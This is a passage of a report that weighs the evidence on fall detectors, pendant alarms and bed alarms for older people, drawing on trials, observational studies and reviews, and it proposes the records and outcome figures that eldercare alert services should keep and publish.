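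IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends evidence of who reviews the system, what that person may decide, when they must intervene and who they escalate to. In a care home, this means recording the name of the carer responsible for alerts on each shift, because a log showing that an alert reached 12 phones does not establish who was supposed to respond.

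Somebody who is with the person should also record when help arrives. Without that record, a six-hour response time like the longest in Lancashire could be a real wait or an alert that a carer forgot to clear.

A fall that raised no alert leaves none of the entries in the table, so the device must also store some data that it did not report. Otherwise, nobody can tell why the alert failed. Useful records include test signals, battery level, whether anyone was wearing the device, and movements that scored just below the threshold. If the person fell at 02:10 and the device recorded a score of 0.46, the threshold was too high to catch that fall. If it recorded no movement at all, the device was probably in a drawer or broken.

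Keeping every sensor reading indefinitely would intrude too much on a person's home life. A service could delete detailed readings after 30 days unless somebody reports an emergency, in which case every party must preserve its records at once. The contract should require this and give the commissioner the right to obtain the records even if the supplier closes or loses the contract.

Logs of alerts and decisions need to be kept much longer than the AI Act's minimum of six months. The inquest into the Clealls' deaths ended more than three years after the fire, and people in England usually have three years to bring an injury claim, or longer if they lack mental capacity. A commissioner can test the arrangement by picking an old alert at random and asking for all five records, since a supplier that can't produce them for a routine alert probably won't be able to after a death.

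## Judging whether the service leaves people better off

A detector can work and bring help sooner without leaving people better off. In Lancashire, staff seem to have reached fallen residents about eight minutes sooner once the lamps were in use, but faster help could not undo a hip broken in the fall. To find out whether a service keeps people healthier, happier or at home for longer, researchers have to compare its users with similar people who don't have it. Comparing users with their own past can mislead, because very old people tend to become frailer over a year whatever equipment they have.

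### Randomised trials of telecare at home

The largest trial, the Whole Systems Demonstrator, took place in Cornwall, Kent and the London borough of Newham. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2013) reports results for 2,426 of the 2,600 people who joined, all of whom had social care needs. The researchers randomly assigned 238 general practices to telecare or usual care, so everyone from one practice was in the same group. Of these practices, 217 supplied participants. The telecare group got a base unit, a pendant and an average of about four other devices, such as bed sensors and smoke detectors. The other group got the usual care in their area.

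| Outcome over 12 months | Telecare | Usual care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Went into hospital at least once | 46.8% | 49.2% |
| Emergency admissions per 100 people | 65 | 57 |
| Admissions for falls per 100 people | 14 | 11 |
| Moved permanently into a care home | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| Died | 8.7% | 8.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in the first row became significant when the researchers adjusted for age, illness and earlier use of services, but not when they adjusted for a standard score of each person's risk of admission.

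The trial is good evidence against a large effect on hospital admissions. At best, telecare reduced the share of people admitted to hospital by about 13%. The trial provides almost no evidence about care homes, because so few people moved into one that the true effect could be anything from a 45% reduction to a 43% increase. It also provides little evidence about automatic fall detection, because recruitment began in 2008, fewer than a quarter of the telecare group had a fall detector, and "usual care" could include a pendant alarm. The trial therefore mostly tested whether adding more sensors helped.

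Howard, Gathercole and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living*, describe a second English trial, ATTILA, for people with dementia. It randomly assigned 495 people living at home to either a full package of technology or a basic one with, at most, smoke and carbon monoxide detectors and a pendant. People with the full package moved into care homes at a 16% lower rate, but the true effect could be anywhere from 37% lower to 12% higher. Before adjustment, the rate was 25% lower, partly because that group happened to be less disabled at the start.

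Unexpectedly, twelve people with the full package moved because of safety concerns, compared with four in the other group. Howard and colleagues suggest that more technology may make people more aware of risks. If so, an alert system could hasten the move it was supposed to delay. But these numbers are small and come from one of many comparisons. Fewer people with the full package moved because they could no longer manage daily activities (14, compared with 29).

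People with the full package also rated their own quality of life lower. Over two years, the difference was equivalent to losing about 38 days in full health. Many participants did not answer these questions, and carers' ratings showed no difference, so this result does not prove that the technology made users unhappy, but it is a reason to keep asking them how they feel.

The two packages compared in ATTILA were less different than they sound, with technology costing an average of £322 per person in one group and £214 in the other. Professionals also often recommended equipment that did not match the person's assessed needs. Howard and colleagues call this a potentially major limitation, but add that it reflects normal practice in England. A council that matched equipment to needs more carefully might get better results, but the trial cannot show how much better.

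### People who bought an alarm and people who didn't

Neither English trial compared alarms with no alarm. An Australian study, *Personal emergency alarms* (De San Miguel, Lewin and colleagues, 2017), came closer by following 295 people over 65 who had enquired about a pendant alarm, some of whom then bought one. The researchers phoned them every month for a year. The results cover the 157 buyers and 65 non-buyers who finished the study without changing groups.

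| | Buyers | Non-buyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergencies | 83 | 71 |
| Got help by using the alarm | 27 | – |
| Got help by phone | 22 | 25 |
| Somebody else was already there | 25 | 33 |
| Had to crawl to furniture to get up | 3 | 10 |
| On the floor or incapacitated for an hour or more | 3 | 1 |

Buyers did not spend less time on the floor than non-buyers, and about the same share of people in each group had an emergency that led to a hospital visit (57% of buyers and 63% of non-buyers). All three buyers who had a long lie were wearing the alarm but did not press it. One was drifting in and out of consciousness and forgot she had it, so an automatic detector might have helped her. Another wanted to get up by himself. The third did not want an ambulance, so she crawled to the phone to ring a neighbour. She needed a better explanation of the service, because she did not know that it could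 have rung the neighbour for her.

The alarm seems to have done more for people's confidence. Both groups felt less safe by the end of the year, but buyers' average score fell from 8.2 to 7.8 on a scale of 0 to 10, while non-buyers' fell from 8.0 to 6.6. The share of people who restricted their activities for fear of falling rose by 16 percentage points among non-buyers and barely changed among buyers. This could affect health in the long run, because people who move less tend to lose strength.

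People who choose to buy an alarm may differ from those who don't in ways that no statistical adjustment can remove. The buyers were about three years older, and more of them died during the study. The researchers also left out 23 non-buyers and nine buyers who changed groups. If some of those non-buyers bought an alarm after a frightening fall, leaving them out made life without an alarm look safer than it was. With only four long lies, the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

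Although 78% of buyers said that fast help in an emergency was a benefit of having the alarm, they waited about as long for help as non-buyers. A satisfaction survey therefore can't establish whether help reaches people sooner, though it can show whether they feel reassured.

### Bed and chair alarms

A bed alarm sounds when someone starts to get up, so staff can arrive before a fall. It should therefore reduce falls directly, which a fall detector cannot do.

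Ronald Shorr and colleagues tested bed alarms in 16 nursing units of an American hospital, with 27,672 patients over 18 months. Half the units received training and encouragement to use the alarms. According to HFM Magazine's *360 bed alarms fail to reduce patient falls*, these units used alarms almost 36 times as much as the others but had no fewer falls or injuries. Shorr partly blamed frequent false alarms, which led nurses to ignore warnings, and pointed out that a patient may already have fallen by the time the alarm sounds.

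More recently, *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reported a ten-month trial of reducing or stopping the use of bed and chair alarms on 18 hospital wards in Melbourne. Each ward began with its usual alarm use. At a randomly chosen time, it either cut alarms to fewer than 3% of patients or tried to stop using them.

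Before the trial, a committee of managers and clinicians voted that the alarms would have to prevent two falls per 1,000 patient-days, or roughly two a month on a full 30-bed ward, to be worth their cost and disturbance. Eldercare services rarely state this trade-off so openly.

Wards that reduced their alarms had an estimated 0.22 more falls per 1,000 patient-days than before, on top of a usual rate of about ten. The highest plausible increase was just under the committee's limit of two, so reducing alarms was narrowly acceptable. For wards told to stop using alarms, the estimate was 0.90 more falls and the highest plausible increase was 3.68, so the trial could not show that stopping was acceptable. Many wards also did not follow their instructions. Those told to stop using alarms did so in only 29 of 45 monthly records.

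These trials could have missed a benefit from bed alarms, because most patients never had one. Even the American units that promoted alarms used them on only about 6% of patient-days. Suppose one patient in ten has an alarm, these patients would otherwise account for a quarter of all falls, and the alarms prevent half of those falls. The ward's falls would drop by an eighth, or a little over one per 1,000 patient-days. The Melbourne trial was not precise enough to detect a difference that small.

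Pooling earlier trials does little to show whether alarms prevent falls. The published plan for the Melbourne trial, *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty*, cites a 2018 review that combined two trials of bed and chair alarms. The risk of falling was 7% lower with alarms, but the plausible range was from 62% lower to more than twice as high. Considine, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Nurses’ experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care*, note that no randomised trial of alarms on their own has found a significant effect on falls or injuries.

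The most plausible explanation is that help comes too late. Pu and colleagues cite earlier observations in which 52% of alarms were false and a nurse who was not already in the room took an average of 65 seconds to respond. Although that would be a very fast response to someone already on the floor, it is too slow to reach a person before they stand up.

### Fewer ambulance calls, according to weaker studies

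The Lancashire evaluation includes a review of 29 papers and reports on fall detection devices, most from 2015 or later. The results look more promising for what happens after a fall than for preventing one.

| Outcome | Findings in the review | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls | Most studies found no significant reduction | Mixed, some with control groups |
| Ambulance calls | All four reports described fewer | Earlier rates, or participants' opinions |
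| Long lies | All three studies described fewer | Earlier rates only |
| Hospital stays | The summary counts seven studies as finding fewer | Mixed |

The evidence on hospital stays is weaker than you would expect from seven studies. One is the Berlin trial of motion sensors and pendants by Zoellick and colleagues. Capstick and colleagues say elsewhere that it found no significant reduction in hospital use or costs and no improvement in quality of life. Another reports opinions from a round-table discussion. Two tested wearable hip protectors, which are meant to prevent fractures rather than summon help. Two of the other three compared care homes only with the same homes at an earlier time.

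Some of the ambulance figures are also hard to believe. The lamp's maker, Nobi, credits a pilot in eight rooms with 621 fewer ambulance calls, or about 78 per room. The figure may be a projection or cover a larger area, but it should not count as a measured result. Even makers who report their results honestly may choose the home, period and measure that look best.

Even independent studies of the same device can disagree. Capstick and colleagues consider an Australian cost study the strongest they found. It reports that a wearable sensor, which warned nurses when a patient was at risk of falling, reduced falls and costs in geriatric units. But the main trial of the same system found no reduction in falls. The odds of falling were about 1.5 times as high with the sensor, a difference that could be due to chance. Good results from some of the wards in a trial justify testing the device again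 but don't justify buying it for everyone.

### Why hospital admissions are a poor test

Weak comparison groups explain much of the gap between promising pilots and disappointing trials, but the trials also measured outcomes that alerts can barely affect. In the usual-care group of the Whole Systems Demonstrator, falls caused only about one hospital admission in nine. An alert sent after a fall cannot undo a fracture, and it may lead to an admission by revealing an injury that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

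Suppose that 1,000 people each fall once a year, that 15% of the falls end in a long lie, and that a service halves this share, preventing 75 long lies. If one in five of those would have put someone in hospital, 15 fewer people are admitted. Without telecare, about 490 of the 1,000 would have been admitted, so the number admitted falls by only 3%. The largest telecare trial could not have detected such a small drop, although preventing 75 long lies would be a considerable achievement. Trials of fall detectors should therefore count long lies, but almost none of the controlled studies did.

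Poor uptake also lowers the measured benefit. Capstick and colleagues report that low participation may explain the lack of effect in Berlin. In the Australian study, 32% of buyers never wore the alarm in the shower and 22% never wore it in bed. If half the people in a trial don't use their device, the average benefit is about half of what users get. That average is still the right figure for a council deciding whether to pay for the service, but it is a poor guide for someone who would wear the alarm all the time.

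### Reassurance, privacy and company

Much of what people gain or lose from an alert system has nothing to do with its accuracy. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls* (Stephen, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of alarms that sound when someone moves. Most of the studies took place in hospitals, half covered only staff views, and care home residents were barely represented.

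Patients mostly rated alarms as comfortable and unintrusive in questionnaires, but in interviews far more of them described feeling offended, restricted or watched than reassured. Short questionnaires may not cover these experiences, and patients may not like to criticise their care on a form. A service that wants to know about privacy should therefore talk to some of its users at length.

An alarm can restrict someone without touching them. If staff hurry in and ask a resident to sit down every time she stands up, she may stop trying to get up, and moving less makes her weaker and more likely to fall. In one study in the review, 30% of patients and relatives considered alarms a form of restraint, compared with 21% of staff. In 2017 the US agency that runs Medicare classed alarms as a passive restraint and advised care homes to limit their use. Some American care homes had already begun removing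 them because staff seemed to be waiting for the alarm instead of learning what each resident needed. In one care home that discussed such decisions openly, falls were seen as "less important than taking people's freedom away".

This concern applies more to bed alarms than to fall detectors, which sound only after a fall and might give someone the confidence to move about. Noise is a problem with both. Patients on the Melbourne wards that tried to stop using alarms reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less often, but did not rate their sleep as better overall.

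Technology can also replace company. Of the Australian alarm buyers, 70% said the alarm had not changed how often they were in contact with family, and 13% said it had reduced contact a lot. Two thirds of that 13% were happy that relatives had stopped constantly checking on them, and the rest did not mind. People who were lonelier to begin with might feel differently.

Paid care is harder to assess. In the Whole Systems Demonstrator, both groups received home care for about 15 weeks of the year, so there is no sign that telecare replaced it. But the researchers counted weeks in which someone received care, not hours or visits, so the figure would have stayed the same if a council had cut a person's visits from two a day to one. Fewer visits can also be welcome. Care providers in the Lancashire review said that residents slept better when staff no longer had to open the door for routine checks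 at night.

Alarms take up staff time even when nobody falls. Six Australian health services spent an estimated 11% of their fall-prevention resources on alarms, including staff time to fit and respond to them. Nurses worried that patients with alarms took attention away from those without, and some patients set off their alarms on purpose to get help faster. Many staff kept using alarms they doubted because they feared blame if someone fell without one, so a manager who wants to reduce alarm use will have to promise to support staff when a fall happens.

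### How many false alarms people accept

Stephen and colleagues' review gives no figure for how many false alarms staff, users or families find acceptable. It suggests that the number depends on how people weigh an interruption against a missed fall. Nurses complained about false alarms but generally accepted the extra work if it might prevent a fall. They were less willing to respond when too many patients had alarms. Staff in some care homes switched alarms off, left dead batteries in place or said their pagers were broken.

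Who receives the alert also matters. In one care home, alarms sounded throughout the building and everyone was supposed to listen, which added to the workload and led to confused responses. Where staff could adjust alarms to each resident, they responded more calmly. But workers elsewhere preferred building-wide alerts, because sending alerts to a few named people overburdened those people.

Families may accept more false alarms than staff because they don't have to answer them, and because they often expect too much of the system. Several studies in the review found relatives who believed that an alarm almost guaranteed there would be no falls. Staff should correct this belief when they install the system, or families will feel misled when the first fall happens.

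People bothered by false alarms may wear the device less instead of complaining. Some Australian buyers took their alarm off at night because they worried about setting it off in their sleep. This may have prevented some false alarms, but it left them without protection when they got up to use the bathroom. Watching what people do after a few false alarms is therefore more useful than asking how many they would tolerate. If people who have three false alarms in a month wear the device less the next month, the service has learned that three a month is too many for them.

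### What a service should publish

The following figures should cover everyone the service accepted, including people who later stopped using it, and appear at least once a year.

- **Time until help arrived:** the median, the slowest tenth, and the number of people who waited more than an hour, including those whose emergency raised no alert.
- **Missed emergencies:** the number found, how the service looked for them, and the cause of each.
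- **False alarms:** the average per person per month, the range between people, and the number that led to a visit.
- **Use:** the share of people wearing or using the device by day and at night, and the number who gave it up, with their reasons.
- **Health and independence:** ambulance calls, hospital admissions after falls, moves into care homes and deaths, alongside the same figures for similar people without the service.
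- **Daily life:** whether people feel safe, move about freely and have enough company, according to interviews by someone who does not work for the service or its supplier.
- **Human time:** hours that staff and relatives spend on alerts, and any care visits or night checks that the service has replaced.
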